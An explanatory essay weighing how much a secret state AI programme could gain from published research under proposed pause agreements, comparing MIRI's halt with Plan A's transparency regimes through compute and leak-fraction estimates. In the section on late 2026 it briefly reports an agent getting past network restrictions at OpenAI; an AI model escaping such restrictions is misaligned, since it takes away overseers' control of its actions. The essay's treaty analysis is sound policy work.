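# Whether a covert AI research programme can exploit public results under a pause agreement

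## What would a pause agreement forbid, and what would a cheater want?

A pause agreement would commit states to stop or slow specified kinds of AI development. No such agreement exists, but researchers have worked out in some detail what one might contain, and any version has to account for a party that signs and then cheats. Suppose the United States and China agree to a pause. Both end their largest training runs and admit inspectors to their data centres, but one of them keeps a few hundred researchers and some undeclared chips at a site the inspectors don't know about. These researchers publish nothing, but they read every paper the other country's laboratories publish and download whatever code and models those laboratories release.

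A covert programme is AI research or training that a party to the agreement conducts secretly and in breach of it. The programme can use what other parties publish while keeping its own results secret. This could be a large advantage, depending first on how much the honest parties keep publishing and on what the cheater wants.

### Chips, algorithms and weights

Developers train a modern AI model by running a program that feeds it an enormous quantity of data and repeatedly adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve its outputs. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training.

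Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that this process takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Because chips differ, analysts measure a stock of them in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power. H100e can be converted to FLOP, and back, if we know how long the chips run. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* considers a very large case, in which 27 million H100e running for 100 days perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or roughly 1.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for each chip. At that rate, a thousand H100e would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about nine days.

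AI capability depends on methods and data as well as chips. Researchers keep improving both, so the same capability takes less compute every year. This is called "algorithmic progress". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the historical rate at a factor of three per year, following an earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues. Some of this progress came in jumps. On the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

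Effective compute combines the two halves:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

After three years at the historical rate, algorithmic efficiency has risen 27-fold, so a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP does what 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have done at the start. Chips are physical objects that somebody has to buy, ship, house and power, whereas an algorithm fits in a paper and often in a researcher's memory. Efficiency multiplies what chips can do, so every improvement the covert team reads about makes all its hidden chips more useful.

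### A halt and a managed slowdown

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want a full halt because they are concerned about superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They argue that nobody knows how to align such a system (make it pursue the goals people intend), and that the only acceptable course is to prevent anyone from building one until somebody does. Under their proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition of as many states as possible, and the halt might last for decades.

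The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would require approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. People could continue to use existing models. The coalition would track down the world's AI chips and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100 equivalents, worth about $500,000 at 2025 prices, outside a monitored site. At the rate worked out above, that many chips would take five or six days to reach the lower threshold and about a year and a half to reach the upper one.

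A cap on compute alone would become less effective as algorithms improved. If they kept improving threefold a year, the smallest cluster that inspectors had to watch would shrink by two-thirds each year, until ordinary consumer computers became dangerous. So the MIRI proposal also restricts research that produces better algorithms. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and they do not claim that the agreement would be foolproof. They name two threats that could defeat it: covert, state-backed projects in member countries, and countries that never join.

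The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published a different design in July 2026. Its long scenario, *AI 2040*, describes a course called Plan A, which the group recommends but does not predict. In Plan A, decisive action by the two governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The deal begins much as MIRI's does. According to the unofficial *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country declares its computing infrastructure and the whole world stops training new models. In the scenario, this stop begins in 2029 and lasts about six months.

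After that, training resumes. Nearly all AI chips are by then in data centres that both governments audit, and the existing companies go on developing models there under a shared limit on capability. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed some of the scenario's text, describes how the two states raise this limit together, at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop again, at systems about as capable as the best human experts, and use them to work on alignment. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo gave the plan's principles as buying time, making research transparent, spreading AI widely, and keeping the progress reversible. Reversibility means that if the deal collapses, the data centres built under it should not survive to power a faster race.

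Astral Codex Ten explains why Plan A doesn't simply keep AI development stopped. Arms control treaties tend to lapse, and the race would then restart, perhaps in worse conditions, since chips and algorithms keep improving in the meantime. A hidden project would also make progress eventually. The forecasters think it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so the honest parties should have finished what they want to do by then. The time a covert programme would need therefore helps set Plan A's timetable. MIRI's authors start instead from the difficulty of alignment, and they doubt that a pause of, say, five years would be enough. The two camps are closer than this suggests. In passages quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the scenario's authors say that a full stop (Plan S) is the better choice for anyone who thinks the deal would be stable and sees little safety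 benefit in building more capable systems early on.

### What is left to read

The two designs would leave a covert programme with very different public research to draw on. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, assumes that nobody discovers any new algorithms under a complete shutdown, one of several regimes it compares. That assumption is too simple for a real agreement. MIRI's version allows small training runs and narrow applications such as self-driving cars, and some of that work would probably be useful for general models as well. A treaty also can't withdraw what people have already published, so a cheater would start with all the open literature up to the day of signature. Still, if the research ban held, the literature on building more capable general models would stop growing, and the covert team would have to make most further progress by itself.

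Plan A is designed to keep the literature growing. It would make almost all algorithms public at once while keeping the weights of the most advanced models secure. Suppose, for illustration, that permitted research improves algorithms by a factor of 1.5 a year, which is well below the historical rate. A covert programme with a fixed stock of chips could then increase its effective compute 7.6-fold in five years just by reading and copying published work.

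The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 transparency plan* accepts that algorithms will probably reach covert projects, and its main remedy is to develop fewer algorithms that could leak. In the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, a member of the team explains that the scenario lets the open parties add a great deal of compute but holds down algorithmic progress, because algorithms diffuse to covert projects and compute does not.

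Plan A is less bad for the honest parties than this suggests, because they also advance. A slowdown gives the cheater plenty of new research to read, while a halt gives it little, but under a slowdown the honest parties keep getting stronger as the cheater tries to catch up.

### Gaining a lead and reaching a danger

A cheater might want to get ahead of the other parties for military or economic advantage. Or it might want, or develop by accident, a capability that the agreement exists to prevent, whether or not anyone else is ahead of it. These two aims are easily confused in discussions of covert programmes, but public results affect them very differently.

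Suppose that the cheater's hidden stock of chips is one-hundredth of what the open parties use for research. Reading public results can at best make its algorithms as good as theirs. It would then have a hundredth of their effective compute, and further reading would not change that ratio. To take the lead, it would need algorithms a hundred times better than the public ones, which by definition it cannot find in public. At the historical rate, the whole field would need more than four years to make that much progress, and a small secret team would have to make it alone and keep the results secret.

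Now suppose instead that some dangerous capability requires a fixed amount of effective compute, a hundred times what the cheater has at the start. If public algorithms improve by a factor of 1.5 a year, the programme reaches that level in a little over eleven years without making any discoveries of its own. At the old threefold rate, it takes a little over four. If a halt really stopped research, the programme could never get there just by reading public results. The calculation is crude, since effective compute predicts capability only loosely and a working team would also make its own discoveries. But it shows how a covert programme can be dangerous even if it has no hope of catching up.

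Which aim matters more depends on what one fears. Scher and colleagues hold that anyone who builds superintelligence threatens everyone. On that view, a cheater in second place is about as dangerous as one in first. Someone who mainly fears losing a war to a rival cares about relative capability, and can tolerate a covert programme that stays far behind.

The aims can also overlap. Both groups worry about AI that can do AI research, because such systems could improve their successors very quickly. *AI 2040*, in its default trajectory, puts only two months between AI that outperforms top human experts and superintelligence, and gives this as a reason for keeping the weights of advanced models closed. If progress is that fast, a cheater that crossed this threshold first might also get the lead. If research automation is slower, or depends heavily on chips, the parties with most of the world's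 chips would have time to respond. Under a full halt the aims overlap even more, since any advance past the frozen frontier is a lead of sorts, though it might be short once the others notice and restart their own, much larger data centres.

A state that only wanted to catch up with the published state of the art could sign the agreement, read the research and comply, because Plan A is meant to let laggards catch up openly. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, written by a staff member of the evaluation organisation METR, supports this openness but notes that the United States would willingly give up a large part of its lead over China. A state would be tempted to run a secret programme to get above the agreement's ceiling, or because it suspected that the other side already had. Scher and colleagues expect that suspicion to be mutual, with each government assuming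 that the other is hiding chips.

### The position in late 2026

A pause agreement is still hypothetical. Each pause in 2026 was one company's decision, and that company could resume when it saw fit. OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks in August, as it recounts in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. In September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after an agent got past network restrictions, the Press Trust of India reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for industry coordination and global cooperation in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which no court can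 enforce.

The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported in September that the first meeting would take place by November. The agenda was modest. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Bessent, who announced this, added that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,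 Bessent says*, 2026).

None of these steps limits training or lets one country inspect the other's data centres. Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But Trump told the other leaders at the summit that the United States would oppose global regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips, over Chinese objections. Plan A begins with joint control of the chip supply, which therefore looks a long way off. Plan A estimates a 5 to 20 per cent chance that something like it will happen.

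## What can a covert programme take from public results?

A covert team would get something different from each kind of public result. It can learn a method from a paper, while a downloaded model gives it a working capability without an explanation of how to build one. Failed experiments, if published, can help the team avoid approaches that don't work, and sometimes just knowing that a rival has succeeded is very useful. Publication can't supply hands-on experience or the chips needed to do the work.

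### Papers and code

A machine-learning paper describes a method, reports how much it helped, and often comes with working code. A covert programme that reads it can skip inventing the method, implementing it and testing whether it works, but still has to adapt it to its own models and chips.

Developers who publish their work also borrow a lot this way. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) traced the methods used to pretrain two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. DeepSeek had developed five of the 17 innovations listed for DeepSeek-V3. The other twelve came from outside, including the Transformer and a training procedure from a German university. Barnett notes that developers like to cite their own work, so the borrowed share is probably higher.

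Developers publish less about frontier models than they used to. OpenAI's 2020 GPT-3 paper gave the model's size, training data mix and compute. In its GPT-4 report three years later, OpenAI withheld all three. Epoch AI's table of models lists a compute figure of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, rated "confident", but only a speculative 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5 and no figure for GPT-5.5. Today's reader therefore gets detailed accounts of methods from somewhat behind the frontier and has to guess about the frontier itself. Plan A's openness about algorithms would reverse this.

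### Models to download

An open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, helps a covert programme more than any other public result because it replaces an entire training run. By Epoch AI's estimate, DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model from December 2025, took 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the level at which MIRI's treaty would ban a run. Repeating that run would take more than a month on a thousand H100e, and over six years on the 16 chips that the treaty lets anyone keep.

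Running a model takes far less hardware than training one. An August 2025 finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the organisation's findings, is that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year or less. A covert team could immediately use such models to write code or sort training data. They can do skilled work. In an October 2026 test on the same list, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

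Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the open release of dangerously capable models as a "persistent and irreversible" risk, because nobody can recall the copies.

A covert team that downloads a model's weights can't learn from them how the developer prepared its data or which experiments it abandoned, so the weights are a poor guide to building the next model. The team can train the downloaded model further, but it must use its own compute for each additional step.

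### Answers from deployed models

Many of the best models are closed, meaning their developers sell access but keep the weights. A covert team can still learn from them through distillation, which means training its own model on their outputs. The stronger models' answers serve as worked examples, replacing data that the team would otherwise have to collect or pay experts to write.

Distillation has limits as a route to the frontier. The team needs a reasonably good model to start from and chips to train it on, and its model is unlikely to surpass the teacher across the board by imitation alone. Unlike reading a paper, distillation also exposes the team to the provider, which sees the queries, can look for unusual patterns and can close the account.

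In February 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of distilling their models at scale without permission. The accusers are competitors, and even a complete record of the queries wouldn't show how much they contributed to the resulting models' ability. If the charges are right, though, some of the fast catching-up of recent years came from access to closed models, and developers would have caught up less using papers alone. The charges also suggest that a provider can notice heavy use, so a programme that depends on secrecy might prefer models it can download and run in private.

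### News of failure and success

Researchers publish failures less often than successes, but a published failure can be very useful to someone with few chips. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended a way of dividing a training budget between a bigger model and more data. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that the recommendation put too little into data, and proposed the approach now called Chinchilla scaling, after their model. Barnett estimates that their experiments took about 10²³ FLOP. A reader can use the correction without repeating those experiments, and avoids wasting compute on every later run.

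Outsiders can learn where to look from a public success, even if the developer explains little. Suppose ten ideas each cost the same to test and only one works. A team that learns which one works can spend a tenth of what it would cost to test them all. Most estimates of research costs omit this saving because they count published experiments and leave out those that led nowhere.

The best recent example is the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and said little about how it had trained it. Four months later DeepSeek-R1 became the first really capable open reasoning model, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on the WeirdML benchmark. Open models had taken more than a year to match GPT-4. The difference suggests that it helps to know a method works, even without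 the details, but two cases can't establish how much. DeepSeek may already have been working on reasoning models, and it had a strong model of its own, DeepSeek-V3, to build on. GPT-4 also took more computation to train. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than six times as much as DeepSeek-V3.

### How quickly open developers catch up

In May 2026 Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and found the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. The test is generous to open models, because it counts one as level if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of resampled comparisons. When Epoch required the open model to score higher outright, the lag grew to six months. The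 average gap in score was about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

The real lag is probably longer than four months. Epoch observes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to the public ones, and that closed laboratories sometimes hold back their best models. *How far behind are open models* estimates that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), found a similar discrepancy when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model looked about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen to report, but eight months behind on CAISI's own set, which includes tests that the developer can't have seen. On one of the unseen tests, moving software from one programming language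 to another, it scored 44 per cent against GPT-5.5's 78.

Epoch AI found in October 2026 that open-weight models lagged the frontier by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, where delay matters most to defenders. AISI had found a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

So the open developers are somewhere between four and eight months behind. A covert programme would probably be further behind, because open developers recruit in public, buy or rent chips in bulk, and have many users who find their mistakes. Epoch also takes the best open model from any developer on each day, so its figure describes the fastest of many developers, while a covert programme is only one. A state might make up some of the difference by stealing unpublished work, but that wouldn't be a benefit of publication.

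The figure also depends on the frontier moving. Under a full halt, the frontier would stand still, and the lag would become a rough estimate of how soon a follower with enough chips could catch up, which would be a matter of months. The figure doesn't measure the follower's ability to advance beyond the frontier.

DeepSeek's record is the nearest thing to evidence of how well a developer short of chips can follow the leaders. It trained V3 on about 2,000 H800s, chips that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with American controls on exports to China. By Epoch AI's figures, V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, used less than a sixth of the compute and scored higher. A year later V3.2 came within four points of GPT-5 on perhaps a sixteenth of the compute, though Epoch's figure for GPT-5's compute is speculative. A capable team with a few thousand chips can evidently reproduce what the leaders could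 do a year or two earlier. But the compute figures cover final training runs and leave out earlier experiments. DeepSeek has also worked in the open throughout, and it was still well behind the leaders in CAISI's comparison.

### What doesn't get published

Practical know-how is the hardest thing to put in a paper. Large training runs break in many ways, and engineers learn from experience which warning signs matter. For example, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with a series of published recipes from 2019 to 2025. Their version of the GPT-3 recipe became unstable on one dataset, and a later recipe did worse than GPT-2's at the largest size they tried, though noise in the test may explain that second result. They say results depend heavily on settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step of training changes the weights.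 These were old, well-documented methods on tiny models, and a covert team training a large model from a paper that leaves out half the settings would have more trouble.

Much training data, though not all, is public, so a covert team can download it. Patel and Han found that better public datasets raised efficiency 12-fold between 2019 and 2025, compared with 3.7-fold for better model recipes. The 2019 dataset held only pages that Reddit users had linked to. The 2025 dataset was built from a scrape of the whole web, using trained classifiers to pick out the useful parts.

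A covert programme can't download what laboratories pay experts to write, or the practice environments in which they train models by trial and error. Patel and Han didn't test either, but they think that many of the gains of the past two years have come from reinforcement learning, the kind of training that uses such environments. Their public datasets were mostly different selections from the same scrape, and there is a limit to how much one can improve a fixed stock of text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that most of what people call algorithmic progress has been better data. If so, a ban on publishing algorithms would leave out much of what drives progress, and publishing them would help a covert programme less than it seems to.

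As part of Plan A, *AI 2040* recommends that regulators steer companies towards improvements that don't spread easily, such as large libraries of training environments and software designed together with the hardware. Companies would rely less on new architectures, because those spread easily.

A covert team with a perfect copy of every method would still have only its own chips, and there is some dispute over how useful the methods would then be.

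### Discovering a method and profiting from it

Barnett, who works at MIRI, asked how much compute it takes to invent better methods. The study catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett used the original paper to work out the total compute for all the experiments it describes and the capacity of the hardware.

Many of the innovations took little computation to develop. The experiments behind the Transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips of a 2016 design, and one H100e could repeat them in less than a day. A quarter of the innovations needed negligible computation, because they are faster ways of doing the same mathematics and can be confirmed without a full training run. If regulators had capped total operations at what GPT-2 used, or hardware at eight H100s, researchers could still have made about half of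 the discoveries. MIRI's thresholds would have prevented even fewer. On Barnett's totals, 24 of the 36 innovations needed less than 10²² FLOP, the range that the treaty would leave unrestricted, and none reached 10²⁴. This helps explain why MIRI also wants to restrict the research itself.

In some ways, the catalogue understates how much compute research takes. It includes only successes, often omits the later, larger experiments that confirmed a method at scale, and leaves out whatever closed laboratories have discovered but not published. On the other hand, researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to use them sparingly, so a team short of compute could probably have managed with less than the papers report.

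The compute needed to develop an innovation is also rising. Among innovations that needed a meaningful amount, the total per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, and Barnett projects that the median will be around 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028. A thousand H100e would take nine days to perform that much computation at the rate given earlier, or several weeks at more realistic speeds. A covert programme of that size could still make discoveries, but it wouldn't have enough compute for many failed attempts.

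Having a good method and getting much out of it are separate matters, however. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, set out to explain an earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They compare methods by a "compute-equivalent gain". If the old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance, the new one needs

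C / f(C)

where f(C) is the gain. The usual estimates treat this gain as the same number at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues allowed it to vary with C.

The researchers began with a small Transformer, swapped its modern components for older ones, and measured how much compute the model needed each time to reach the same error. Most of the changes were worth less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from the LSTM, the design the Transformer replaced, gave a gain of 7.9. Multiplying the individual gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even after adding other people's estimates for better data and other things they hadn't tested, the researchers reached only about 76, far short of 22,000.

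They then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023, they obtained

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360

The Transformer accounts for a factor of 352 in the gain, the Chinchilla correction for a factor of 3.7, and all the improvements that help equally at every scale for a combined factor of 2.6. Measured in logarithms, the Transformer and Chinchilla account for 88 per cent of the gain, and both help more as compute increases.

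This is a long extrapolation, because the largest models in the experiment were thousands of times smaller than today's. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that their multipliers are sensitive to the slope of the LSTM's curve. They ran no experiments on data and tested no innovations from after 2023. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) overstates this evidence when it calls the case for large-scale bias conclusive. But Patel and Han, using different methods, also found slow progress at small scale. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, public recipes and datasets together improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15-fold over six years, compared with 729-fold at the threefold annual rate.

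This complicates the earlier formula for effective compute, which uses one figure for algorithmic efficiency at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes the extreme alternative, in which better algorithms raise capability only as long as a developer has enough training compute to use them. A developer without that compute gains nothing by reading about a better method. The truth is probably somewhere between the two models, which would make the 7.6-fold gain in the earlier example close to an upper limit.

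How reassuring this is depends on what counts as small. The table converts some of the quantities above into time on 16 and on 1,000 H100e, at the rate used earlier. Real training runs would take longer, because they never keep their chips fully busy.

| Amount of compute | FLOP | 16 H100e | 1,000 H100e | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments behind the Transformer | 4 × 10¹⁹ | half an hour | half a minute | Barnett |
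| Scale of the 3,360-fold gain | 1.3 × 10²² | 7 days | 3 hours | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Experiments behind Chinchilla scaling | 1.05 × 10²³ | 2 months | 22 hours | Barnett |
| Training DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 6 years | 5 weeks | Epoch AI |
| Training GPT-5 (speculative) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 100 years | 19 months | Epoch AI |

A state-backed programme with a thousand chips could train models far above the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues place the 3,360-fold gain. Even 16 chips could reach that scale in about a week. The study therefore implies smaller gains for hobbyists with one graphics card, but a covert programme would still benefit from the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling from the first day. It is less certain to benefit from methods that haven't been invented yet. If the open parties develop these methods on a hundred times more compute than the covert team has, the gains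 may be largest at scales that the team can't reach.

Past rates of progress are a poor guide to the value of these future methods. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever-larger models that all use the same modern design. The design's advantage over the LSTM grows by 63 per cent a year, because the LSTM falls further behind as models grow, but its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of two. A covert team starts with today's methods, so the comparison with the Transformer is closer to its situation.

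Barnett's findings and Gundlach's together point to another way that publication helps a covert team a great deal. If the best ideas look modest in small experiments, a small team can test many of them with little compute and still not learn which will matter until somebody tries them at scale. In 2026 the leading laboratories do this and mostly keep the results to themselves. Under Plan A they would go on doing it with growing amounts of compute, and would publish what they found. The covert team could then skip the large experiments, which are the hardest part of research for it to do with limited compute, even if it couldn't use every published method to the full. Under a halt that held, nobody would run those experiments, and the team would have to commit its own chips to ideas that nobody had tested at scale.

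### Could a new paradigm need only a few chips?

All of this assumes that AI will continue to rely largely on large models that learn from enormous amounts of text. Some critics of Plan A think this is the wrong kind of AI to worry about, because they expect researchers to find a fundamentally more efficient way of learning, perhaps closer to how a brain learns, that could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Once someone published it, limits on data centres would be nearly useless. These critics would therefore restrict the circulation of ideas as well as restricting chips.

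The Transformer's history lends the objection some support. A handful of researchers developed the most important design of the past decade on one machine and published it. Reasoning models are a more recent case. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the gain from these models equalled that from a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. A laboratory under export controls built its own reasoning model within months.

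The critics' objection requires a method that takes little compute to find and use and is powerful at small scale, and neither case quite fits. The Transformer took little compute to discover, but on Gundlach's evidence it was most useful to those who could train large models. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which had already taken 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and reasoning models need more compute than ordinary ones to produce their answers. Members of the AI Futures Project reply that sudden improvements of the kind the critics describe have been very rare, and that people have thought about brain-like designs for a long time without success. Gundlach's decomposition supports them at least on the rarity of big jumps of any sort, since it attributes most of a decade's gains to one change of architecture and one correction to how developers allocate their compute.

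The reply is reasonable, but its evidence comes from years when compute kept getting cheaper and more plentiful, so researchers had little reason to look for methods that do without it. Barnett suggests that strict caps could push them towards innovations that suit small systems, and a covert team short of chips would have the same incentive. The evidence may also be biased, since a catalogue of methods from frontier models will tend to miss ideas that work well only on a small scale. And if AI systems take over much of the research, as Plan A expects by the 2030s, the number of people who have tried and failed will be weaker evidence of how hard the problem is.

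A low-compute breakthrough therefore looks unlikely in any given year, but the agreements are meant to last for many years. If the chance were 1 per cent a year, to take an illustrative figure, it would be nearly 10 per cent over the decade that Plan A is meant to gain and 26 per cent over a thirty-year halt. A research ban like MIRI's should lower the annual chance, since fewer people would be looking for such a method and anyone who found one might be unable to publish it. Under Plan A, more people would be looking, and the covert team could read the result as soon as everyone else did. The honest parties' enormous advantage in chips might then matter very little.

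## How much would reach a covert programme under different publication rules?

An agreement that permits some AI research has to specify who may see that research. In its transparency plan of July 2026, the AI Futures Project compares four sets of rules. Under all four, the United States and China could each check what the other is doing with its chips, and the public could keep using AI models. The rules differ in who can see the methods, and therefore in how much a covert programme could copy.

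### Four sets of rules

Under total research transparency, which the AI Futures Project recommends, almost anyone could watch frontier research as it happens. Companies would train models and run experiments in their own "R&D data centres", which auditors from both governments would monitor. The companies would run finished models for customers in separate "inference data centres".

Each R&D data centre would divide its information among three databases. A sealed database holds the weights and some of the training data and settings, and no human, including company staff, can look inside it. An internal database holds nearly everything else, such as code, prompts and the models' written reasoning, which people on site can read. A public database records whatever enters or leaves. Outsiders can request anything in the internal database, and whatever they receive also appears in the public database.

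Outsiders could also buy computing time at the site and work much as the company's own researchers do, for example by running experiments on half-trained models. The main restriction is that only about 1 megabyte of data a second may leave the site, and people would bid for shares of that bandwidth. A covert team would hardly need spies under these rules. It could even use a front company to buy experiments that it lacked the chips to run, though everyone could see the queries.

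Filtered transparency puts the researchers and the chips behind a guarded perimeter, together with American and Chinese auditors. Any information may go in. The auditors write reports on what the models can do and how they work, and the public sees the versions that both sides approve, probably with some parts blacked out. Weights also leave the perimeter for the inference data centres, and researchers leave it to go home. Outsiders can't properly check a safety case (a developer's argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to run), so they have to hope that a fairly small group inside the perimeter will spot the mistakes.

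Algorithmic security is much stricter. The researchers and auditors stay on the site and can't communicate with anyone outside. Only model weights leave, and they go to the inference data centres. Even a redacted report is too risky, because somebody could hide data in its wording. Both governments would have to trust auditors who can tell them very little, and the public would have almost no information.

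The last option is to ban compute-intensive AI research. Inspectors would count chips and visit sites without reading code. There would be no new frontier models, so the public would have no new safety cases to judge. The ban suits a full halt and is incompatible with Plan A, except during that plan's initial halt. The AI Futures Project calls the ban similar to MIRI's proposal, but it is narrower than that proposal, since a ban on large experiments would not have covered many of the innovations Barnett catalogued.

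### What the leak fractions mean

The AI Futures Project guesses that about 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would reach covert projects under total transparency, 47 per cent under filtered transparency and 14 per cent under algorithmic security. It gives no figure for the ban because it assumes that nobody would discover anything new. The authors call the estimates very rough, say they aren't security experts, and would like security experts to make better ones, including estimates of how long the leaks would take. The current estimates ignore delay, so a method that reaches a covert project after four years counts the same as one that reaches it on the day of discovery.

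Under a regime that publishes nearly everything, an estimated 67 per cent of progress would reach a covert programme. The estimate depends on how much progress comes from ideas that travel easily, such as new architectures, and how much comes from large datasets, which mostly stay in the sealed database. Filtered transparency doesn't lower the figure much because people can memorise an algorithm and take it with them when they leave. The AI Futures Project thinks that researchers who were free to come and go would almost certainly report most of the algorithms to their governments. Lowering the figure to 14 per cent would require the authorities to stop researchers from leaving.

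The split between ideas and data is very uncertain. In Patel and Han's small-scale experiments, better datasets accounted for about two-thirds of the progress, measured in logarithms, and better model recipes for the rest. If the same were true at the frontier and all the data stayed sealed, total transparency would give a covert programme only about a third of the progress. But a team that knows how a laboratory built its dataset may be able to build something similar from the public web, and the share could then be well above 67 per cent.

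To see what the fractions imply, suppose that they apply to progress measured in logarithms, so that half of a ninefold improvement is a threefold one. If permitted research makes algorithms g times more efficient each year, and a fraction L of that progress leaks, then after t years the covert programme has gained a factor of

g^(L × t)

The table shows this over five years for the two rates of progress used earlier, 1.5-fold a year and the historical threefold.

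| Publication rules | Leak fraction | Gain at 1.5-fold a year | Gain at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 3.9 | 40 |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 2.6 | 13 |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| All progress, for comparison | 100% | 7.6 | 243 |

A covert programme's gains depend more on the pace of permitted research than on whether transparency is total or filtered. The programme gains 3.9-fold if everything is open and progress is slow, but 13-fold if transparency is filtered and progress continues at full speed, the rate before the pause. Total openness would leak more than filtered transparency at full speed only if permitted algorithms improved by more than about 2.2-fold a year. This supports the AI Futures Project's preference for adding compute over developing new algorithms.

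This comparison makes openness look better than it should, however, because governments could both slow the research and keep it secret. With progress at 1.5-fold a year, total transparency gives the covert programme 1.5 times as much as filtered transparency does, and three times as much as algorithmic security does. So on the AI Futures Project's own numbers, openness helps the covert programme, and its benefits need to outweigh that help.

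It may also be difficult to add compute without getting new algorithms. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) built a model in which investment in compute produces algorithmic progress. From it they derived that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete grows at a rate proportional to the growth of compute. They acknowledge that their experimental evidence is limited, but if they are right, regulators who let companies install many more chips will have to work hard to slow algorithmic progress.

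The table may overstate the gains for a team with few chips. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* notes that the most effective innovations in DeepSeek-V3 work best at scale. Even so, DeepSeek-V3's final training run took only 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million hours on better chips for the largest Llama 3.1 model. A covert programme of DeepSeek's size could probably use most of what leaked, and one with a few dozen chips could use much less of it.

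### Why publish the methods and lock up the weights?

The AI Futures Project expects that stolen weights would greatly speed up covert projects and make misuse more likely. It doesn't think either would necessarily be fatal, but it thinks secure weights are probably essential once AI systems match top human experts.

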